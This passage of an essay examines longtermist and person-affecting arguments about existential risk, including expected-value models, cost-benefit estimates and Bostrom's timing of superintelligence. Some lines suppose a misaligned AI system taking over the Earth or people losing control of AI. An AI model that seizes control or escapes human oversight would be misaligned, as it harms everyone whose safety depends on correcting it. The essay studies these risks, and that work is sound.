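Parfit's claim holds only if more than deaths count. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. But the survivors of the first war could have descendants, while the second would leave no survivors. In the passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit points out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were compressed into a single day, civilisation so far would take up about 0.4 seconds,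 assuming it is 5,000 years old.

The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. If the first war left them permanently at subsistence level, it would be an existential catastrophe too, and the difference in how bad the two wars are would be much smaller.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Only about a quarter of their participants thought that the step from near-extinction to extinction was the larger one. When the researchers told people that the future would be extremely good if humanity survived, about three quarters agreed with Parfit. Many people may therefore disagree with him because they don't think of the long-term future, or don't expect it to be good, rather than because they reject his values.

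### The size of the future

Bostrom estimated the size of the loss in 2013. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, with a billion people alive at any time and each living about a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. A policy that reduced the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), a change too small for anyone to measure, would be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million.

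Bostrom also gave a figure of 10⁵² lives for a civilisation that spreads through space and runs minds on computers. Even if this figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. A reader who posted *help me understand this expected value calculation* on a forum could not reproduce this result. Bostrom's inputs give 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times more than he printed. It is a little worrying that an error this large doesn't affect his conclusion.

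He assumed that lives are usually good, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. He said these assumptions were simplifications. From them he derived the rule of thumb "maxipok", under which people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Since nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, the worst case is always that the world is about to end, and people following maximin would enjoy themselves as if it were.

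Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill defend a more general view called strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in what we ought to do now. Longtermism holds only that they are a main consideration. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) begins with how early we may be in history. Recorded history covers 5,000 years, but humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, and ordinary stars will keep forming for trillions of years.

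Thornley separates a claim about value from a claim about duty in his *Summary* of the paper. The first is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. Someone could accept this and still deny that anyone has a duty to choose such an option. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that there is such a duty, because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small.

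This argument requires not only that the future be large but also that people be able to influence it predictably. A new hospital does a lot of good for fifty years, but nobody can say what difference it will make in the year 12,000. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism, roughly that a few risks matter enormously in a few decisions. Many longtermists hold the more expansive view that the far future should guide nearly everything we do, and would continue to do so even after society had invested heavily in it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects maxipok from within strong longtermism, arguing that many other ways to improve the future have comparable expected value.

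### Thorstad's calculation

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity lasts the whole billion years. Surviving one dangerous century doesn't guarantee that, because another may follow. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) calculated how much this matters. He accepted expected value and even adding up everyone's welfare, so that his opponents couldn't use their ethics to dismiss the result.

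In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now imagine a policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f·r. If humanity survives, it gets v for this century and the same prospects as before, which add up to v/r. The policy therefore gains

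f·r × v/r = f·v

The policy's value does not depend on the risk r. When r is high, the policy is more likely to prevent extinction this century, but survival is worth less because humanity will probably go extinct in some later century anyway. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would gain only v.

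If we compare cuts of one percentage point instead, pessimism about the risk makes each cut less valuable. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, while reducing it from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v.

*High risk, low reward* also considers whether later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. Suppose this century is worth v and value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth 10v and the hundredth 100v. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut gains 4.5v. Growth raises the gains far more for someone who thinks the risk is 0.02% per century, to 500v and about five million v. Assuming that we can reduce risk in every future century at once doesn't help a pessimist much either. Without growth in value,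 cutting a 20% risk by a tenth for ever gains about 0.56v, and cutting it by nine tenths gains 45v.

A high extinction risk thus works like a discount rate. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, so whatever happens then counts for about a ninth as much as it would if survival were certain.

Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that three common mistakes inflate the value of reducing existential risk. One is confusing the risk in one century with the total risk over all time. Bostrom considers reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting another billion years, the risk has to average no more than about 1 in 540,000 per century. Lowering it that far from Ord's 1 in 6 would be an extraordinary achievement.

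### A time of perils that ends

Pessimists can avoid Thorstad's conclusion if the danger is temporary. Let the risk be r this century and drop to q for every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth v/q, so the policy gains f·r·v/q. With r = 0.2, f = 0.1 and q = 0.0001, this comes to

0.1 × 0.2 × v / 0.0001 = 200v

If the risk never falls, the same policy gains 0.1v. The policy costs the same and reduces the danger by the same amount in both cases, but it is worth two thousand times as much if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period of danger the "time of perils", and the case for giving existential risk priority over everything else depends heavily on whether we are in one.

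The time of perils also has to be short. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming the risk is 20% per century for as long as the perils last.

| Length of the perils | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
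| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One has to survive a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense for her to spend nearly everything she has on protection. The other has to survive a year, which she almost certainly won't, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

Pessimists need some reason to expect a drop in risk as large as the one from 20% to 0.01%. Their own reasoning seems to count against such a drop. They think the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies, and people will presumably invent even more powerful ones.

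Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk so much and so quickly. A world government, for example, would care about everyone, not just one nation. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of their governments does. That could make a government take extinction more seriously, but it falls far short of explaining a two-thousandfold reduction in risk.

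Others hope that settling space will protect us. An asteroid is unlikely to hit two planets, but Ord estimated the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. Pessimists worry most about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. A pathogen could travel to Mars on a supply ship, and a few colonists could do little to stop an AI system that had taken over the Earth. Settlements light years away would be safer, but they are probably thousands of years off.

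### Whether growth makes humanity safer

The best argument for a time of perils comes from economics. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from the fact that extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, while staying alive matters more. A rich society should therefore be willing to give up more for safety. The risk rises while society is poor and accepts dangerous technologies, then falls once society is rich enough to be careful. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some claim that pollution follows one.

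In the model, the yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that society actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The other symbols are constants. The risk rises with better technology and falls as society gives up more consumption. The model assumes β is greater than α, so society can become safer without consuming less than before if it spends all the proceeds of growth on safety. A planner chooses x to maximize welfare over time, and may care much less about the future than about the present.

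The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. Doubling people's consumption halves the value to them of one more pound if γ is 1, and reduces it to about 35% if γ is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity can escape man-made catastrophe for good only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise the risk stays too high for too long and a catastrophe eventually happens. Common estimates of γ are above 1. In their simulation with γ at 1.5, economic growth of 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the risk starts to fall about 25 years from now and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is only an illustration.

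Thorstad had criticised an earlier version of the model because its risk came from consumption, whereas pessimists mainly fear technology. The 2024 version addresses this by having technology raise the risk directly. He also objected that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

His most serious objection is to the planner. Each country would prefer to let the others pay for safety, and election cycles give politicians little reason to think beyond a few years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results about policy assume the planner chooses the right policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that models of this kind describe an economy in which humans are still in charge. This is a serious limitation for AI, because if people lose control of AI systems, nobody will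 be left to spend the proceeds of growth on human safety.

AI might also end the time of perils, but Thorstad sets this possibility aside because it raises too many other questions. Bostrom has suggested that a single power with superintelligent AI could prevent every later catastrophe. Perhaps it could, but a power that nobody can challenge might also become a permanent tyranny, which would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

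None of this makes a short time of perils likely, but even a small chance of one greatly raises the value of reducing risk. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, and a 99% chance that it will never fall, the 10% cut is worth 0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v. That is 21 times its value without any such chance. Someone who wants to ignore the possibility has to put its probability well below 1 in 2,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very low probability even to humanity surviving for a full billion years. Thorstad has shown that pessimists need an assumption they rarely defend, but he hasn't shown that the assumption is almost certainly false.

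### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Most of the 2.1v comes from an outcome with a probability of 1%. This looks reasonable, but the same arithmetic applies to much smaller probabilities. On Bostrom's larger figures, a government should reduce the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point rather than save a billion lives for certain. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that a tiny chance of a vast gain can outweigh any ordinary good.

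Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay you with something of immense value. You don't believe him. But if he promises 10³⁰ happy lives and you think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth, the expected gain is ten billion lives. So it seems you should hand over the wallet, and if you hesitate, he can promise more.

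Ignoring probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a billion, is an obvious response, but it makes the result depend on how people divide up a risk. If a factory exposes everyone on Earth to a separate one-in-ten-billion chance of death each day for a year, no single chance reaches the threshold, although the factory will probably kill hundreds of people.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, explains why the problem is so hard to escape. Suppose you can save one life for certain, or trade this for a 99% chance of saving ten. The trade seems good, and so does each further trade that multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 2,000 such trades you have about one chance in 500 million of saving 10²⁰⁰⁰ lives, and otherwise you save nobody. Anyone who finds this absurd has to refuse one of the trades,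 although each looks as good as the one before. One could also say that extra lives add less and less value once there are enough of them. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it also blocks the argument that losing 10⁵² lives is astronomically worse than losing ten billion.

Longtermists can reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, though that is the chance of a catastrophe, not the chance that a particular act will prevent one. A person who donates $1,000 to safety research will almost certainly make no difference. Neither will a person who votes in a national election, yet few people think voters are fanatics. A government that could reduce the risk by one percentage point isn't relying on a tiny probability.

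The objection therefore does most damage to arguments that depend on figures like 10⁵², and much less to ordinary spending on a substantial risk.

### Not knowing the distant effects

Consequentialists have to count all the effects of an act, most of which are impossible to foresee. Even a trivial act, such as helping a stranger across the road in Greaves's example, can change who is born and so who governs centuries later. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we therefore have no idea which acts have the best consequences.

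Greaves answered part of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). We have no more reason to think that helping the stranger will produce a tyrant than that it will prevent one, so these possibilities cancel out in the expected value calculation. She thought it much harder to know what to do when there are specific reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Safety research may be such a case if, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest, it prevents an accident that would have frightened the world into a ban.

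Greaves and colleagues hold that we can reasonably expect some actions to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including reducing the risk of extinction, preventing climate change and guiding the development of AI. Reducing the risk of extinction is the easiest of these to defend, because extinction is permanent, so nobody has to predict how its effects would unfold over a million years.

It is much less clear which policies make extinction less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress across the board usually makes humanity safer, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. In their simulation, jumping ahead ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may well be high. They don't oppose regulation,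 since strict safety policy brings the risk down in their model. But they found in 2024 that if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them, faster progress can either raise or lower the total risk. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous in this way may want to slow it down, even if they value the future just as much as someone who wants to speed it up.

### People who are never born

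Bostrom's most disputed assumption is probably that it makes no difference whether a person already exists. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On person-affecting views like his, people who are never born lose nothing, so the war that kills everyone is worse than the first war mainly because of the other 80 million deaths. Most people would then be right to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater.

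This position is attractive but hard to state without contradiction. John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) explains why. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or the same child with a better life. If being neutral means that adding a child leaves the world exactly as good as before, then both worlds with the child are exactly as good as the world without her, and so exactly as good as each other. But the child is better off in one of them. Defenders can reply that worlds with and without her are not comparable. They also have to explain why it would be wrong to create a child who will live in constant agony, since she too would lose nothing by never existing.

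Adding up everyone's welfare instead has its own notorious problem, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. This view implies that for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

Consequentialism therefore doesn't determine how bad extinction would be until somebody decides which lives count, and consequentialists disagree about that. This weakens the claim that existing ethics already has the answer, but it doesn't show that we need Jonas's. The disagreement may matter less for policy than it seems, because extinction would kill everyone alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that reducing the risk can be worth a great deal even on a person-affecting view. It adds that people who still think risk reduction is a poor use of money may mostly disagree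 about how large the risk is or how easily it can be reduced.

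## The view that duties to living people are enough

An existential catastrophe in which everyone died would kill the roughly 8.2 billion people alive now. Many people think this is reason enough to prevent one, however much future generations matter. On their view, ordinary morality already condemns killing people or taking away all their influence over how they live, and governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on keeping citizens alive, so there is no need for Jonas's imperative or for calculations involving 10¹⁶ future lives.

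People who start from duties to the living still disagree on what to do about AI. Some conclude that governments should spend far more on safety and that AI companies have no right to risk everyone's life. Others reply that living people are already dying of diseases that AI might cure, so developers should hurry.

### What governments already pay to prevent deaths

The US Department of Transportation weighs the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent by using the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this value mainly from the extra pay that people want for dangerous work. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an added 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death. Ten thousand of them together receive an extra $10 million a year, and the added risk kills one of them a year on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

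The same method applies to extinction risk. The US has about 340 million people, so a policy that cut the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives in expectation. At $10 million each, that is worth $3.4 trillion, without counting people in other countries or people not yet born.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten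 times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. On assumptions they find more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million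 per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The least well supported figure here is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a guess, although the package would still break even at about 0.06 points. Most of the money goes on pandemics, where spending is easier to justify because Covid-19 alone cost the US an estimated $16 trillion. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction to require, but nobody can measure whether a research programme achieves it.

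The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that the US gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. The $100,000 figure extrapolates from workers' choices about much smaller risks, and many people couldn't pay that much, but even a tenth of it would justify a great deal of spending.

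The value of a statistical life covers only deaths, not the harm of living under a permanent dictatorship or losing control of one's government to AI systems. Living people have strong claims against such treatment, so ordinary morality gives grounds to condemn it, but a cost-benefit analysis would need some other way to count it. Moreover, if people lost their influence gradually over a century, most of the victims would be people not yet born.

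### Whether a policy for the living is enough

Shulman and Thornley care about future generations, but they think arguments from the size of the future "overshoot". A government that took those arguments literally might cut pensions and medical care to build isolated underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would soon remove such a government. Under a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and US agencies already use this method.

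They argue that the more modest policy would reduce existential risk almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass the test and extra measures partly duplicate them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an outbreak from an engineered pathogen, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

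Refuges for survivors are an exception, since they would save few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments build them if citizens were willing to pay for the sake of humanity's future. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

The claim that little would be lost is more convincing for pandemics than for AI. Monitoring wastewater costs money but takes nothing else away from people. If research failed to make AI safe, and the only effective measure was to halt development for decades, living people would lose whatever AI could have given them. Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't include that kind of loss.

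### The right not to be put at risk

A cost-benefit analysis also ignores whether people agreed to take a risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who sees a drawbridge starting to rise and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did at least ask them. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

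The comparison is inexact because nobody knows the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe, and a useful model does much more good than saving a family five minutes. Häggström thinks the far greater stakes still give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The complaint still applies even though GPT-5 did not cause a catastrophe, because a driver who jumps the gap against his passengers' wishes has wronged them even if he lands safely.

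The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction someone would accept in exchange for AI's benefits, and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying this limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 of them.

One objection is that drivers also expose other people to a risk of death without asking. A right against all such risks would prohibit driving, along with most other activities. To avoid this result, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition. Drivers endanger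 each other to a similar degree and all of them get to travel, while people who never drive still rely on ambulances and delivery vans. The same traffic laws bind everyone, and insurers compensate many of the victims.

Frontier AI does not fit nearly as well. A few companies create the risk, and a rice farmer in Bangladesh who has never used a chatbot bears as much of it as their shareholders do. She doesn't expose them to any comparable danger, and nobody could compensate her family after extinction. Hansson's condition doesn't rule out AI development altogether, because a company could argue that she has more to gain than most people from cheap medicine and better crops. But the company would have to show that she will get these benefits and that they are worth the risk to her, and a general promise that AI will benefit humanity isn't enough to show this.

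Asking every individual for consent, as doctors do before an operation, would not work. Hansson explained why in a 2006 paper that Häggström cites. If everyone had to agree, a single refusal could stop any project that affects the whole world, but if people couldn't refuse, it would be misleading to call their agreement informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

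No institution could hold such a vote at present, and even if one could, the minority would still face a risk they had rejected. Democracies often impose risks on minorities, such as by building nuclear power stations. But people near a power station can usually vote against the government that approved it, while the farmer has no vote in the US.

### Contractualism and the end of humanity

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended contractualism, a moral theory which holds that an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. People can object to a principle only because of how it would affect individuals, so many people's trivial complaints can't together outweigh one person's serious complaint.

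Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this theory in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), which examined four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent future people from existing, it would end intelligent life and civilisation, it would bring existing people pain or an early death, and it could distress them, for instance at the thought that everything they had worked for would end with them. She concluded that only the last two could make it wrong. People who never exist have no point of view from which to object, and she didn't think the loss of civilisation gave any individual the right kind of complaint.

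On her account, the people who recklessly built an AI system that killed everyone would commit a terrible wrong against each victim, and so would the system itself, if it could commit wrongs at all. But a generation that freely decided to have no children might do nothing wrong, even if humanity ended as a result. Jonas would have found this conclusion intolerable. Anyone who agrees with him needs a further principle to reject it, but doesn't need one to condemn an AI catastrophe that kills people against their will.

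Risk is harder for contractualists, who disagree about how to judge it. Johann Frick argued in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we should judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. A vaccination programme can then be justifiable to every child even if it will kill a few of them, provided nobody knows which ones and each child's chances improve. Other contractualists give full weight to the complaints of those who end up dying. If Frick is right, even a substantial risk of extinction might be justifiable to everyone, as long as AI offered each person enough in return.

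### The cost of delay

Technological optimists think AI offers living people enough to justify its risks. Marc Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

The best version of this argument uses the same arithmetic as the case for caution. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the 8.2 billion alive. If AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many people as would die during it. A ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by about 7 points. A delay that did not improve safety would lead to about 60 million avoidable deaths a year, a toll on the scale of a world war.

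The argument depends mostly on the assumption that AI would end all deaths, which is very hard to believe. Malaria still kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, although doctors know how to prevent and treat it. Even if a superintelligent system invented a perfect drug, those children would still need a clinic. New drugs also need trials, which take time because researchers must wait to see how patients respond. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths at first, a year's delay would need to cut the risk by just 0.07 percentage points to be justified.

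The calculation also counts all deaths equally. If AI would give each of the 60 million people ten more years, a year's delay would mean the loss of 600 million years of life. Extinction would mean the loss of about 330 billion, at an average of 40 years per person. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. The required reduction returns to around 0.7 points only if AI would extend everyone's life so much that the old would lose nearly as much by dying as the young.

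A pause in frontier models also doesn't have to stop medical progress. Researchers could keep using specialised AI systems that nobody expects to take over the world, such as those that predict protein shapes. The optimists haven't shown that delay would lead to anywhere near 60 million deaths a year, but they are right that it would do some harm and that advocates of a pause should say what benefits they expect from it.

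### Jones on growth and risk

Longer lives are not the only possible benefit, since AI might also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction this would justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, compared with the 2% economic growth the US is used to, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Society can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has gained. It should continue as long as

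v(c) < g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 in the US today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and people consume about $40,000 a year. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

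How soon that happens depends on γ, which again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and runs a 1-in-3 risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it stops after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is only 5, and society should not start. Jones says he made up the 1% and the 2%, so the results are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on the inputs.

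In a second model, society faces the risk once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk of extinction society should accept. "Unlimited wealth" means that AI immediately makes consumption infinite, and "deaths halved" means that the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Unlimited wealth, deaths halved |
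|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the good that consumption can do anyone is limited, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. That limit doesn't apply to extra years of life, so the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on whether AI would help people live longer, and much less on how rich it would make them.

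Jones's calculation includes people born later as well as the living. He leaves out the options of spending money on safety or waiting until the risk falls. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* cautions that all models of this type take a number describing how individuals weigh consumption and use it to decide how much existential risk humanity should accept. Someone's attitude to risking their savings may be a poor guide to how they feel about risking the lives of everyone they know.

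The model also implies that rich and poor people will disagree about whether to gamble on AI. Extra consumption is worth most to the poor, so they have more reason to take the risk. The executives who run AI companies are already rich, so by this reasoning they should be among the most cautious people in the world.

### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who exist now, setting aside the future lives that his earlier work emphasised. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for someone with serious heart disease who will die before long without it, and rejects the comparison to playing Russian roulette.

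His first calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, they might face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%. Most of the 97% therefore comes from assuming that ageing will be cured.

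But nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, it may pay to wait, although some people will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50% risk of extinction. The formula then gives these results:

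| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths, and if it improves quickly, a few years are enough.

The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom sets the death rate, m₀, at one in forty, or 2.5% a year, so that people have an average of 40 years left, as if they were equally likely to die at any age. That would mean about 205 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number. With the actual rate of 0.7%, the best delay in the middle row rises from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. The right answer lies between these two results, because people alive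 today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

Bostrom's later models take into account that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. This reluctance lengthens the optimal delay somewhat. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A cure for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait.

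The best date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for safer technology. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would bring the date forward. A duty to living people can't settle the date by itself, because their interests conflict.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI development into military laboratories. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance dangerously fast afterwards.

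Häggström finds the paper alarming. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, leaves future generations to later work, and assumes that people care mainly about the length and quality of their lives. Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, few would say even 1%. That is a guess about public opinion, but a fair challenge to a paper that claims to work out what would be good for those people. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison to argue for speed and forget the disclaimers. The reply was that concern for existing people may be just one component of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each component implies.

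Bostrom notes in a footnote that x could also stand for the share of the population that superintelligence is expected to kill, which makes the conflict with rights clearer. The first inequality then also holds for a system certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, since the average is 42 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would call that mass murder. Bostrom's defenders can say that a risk everyone shares equally is different, because each person has the same chance of benefiting. But the argument then depends on fairness as well as life expectancy, and the sick, the healthy, the old and the young don't stand to gain equally from the risk.

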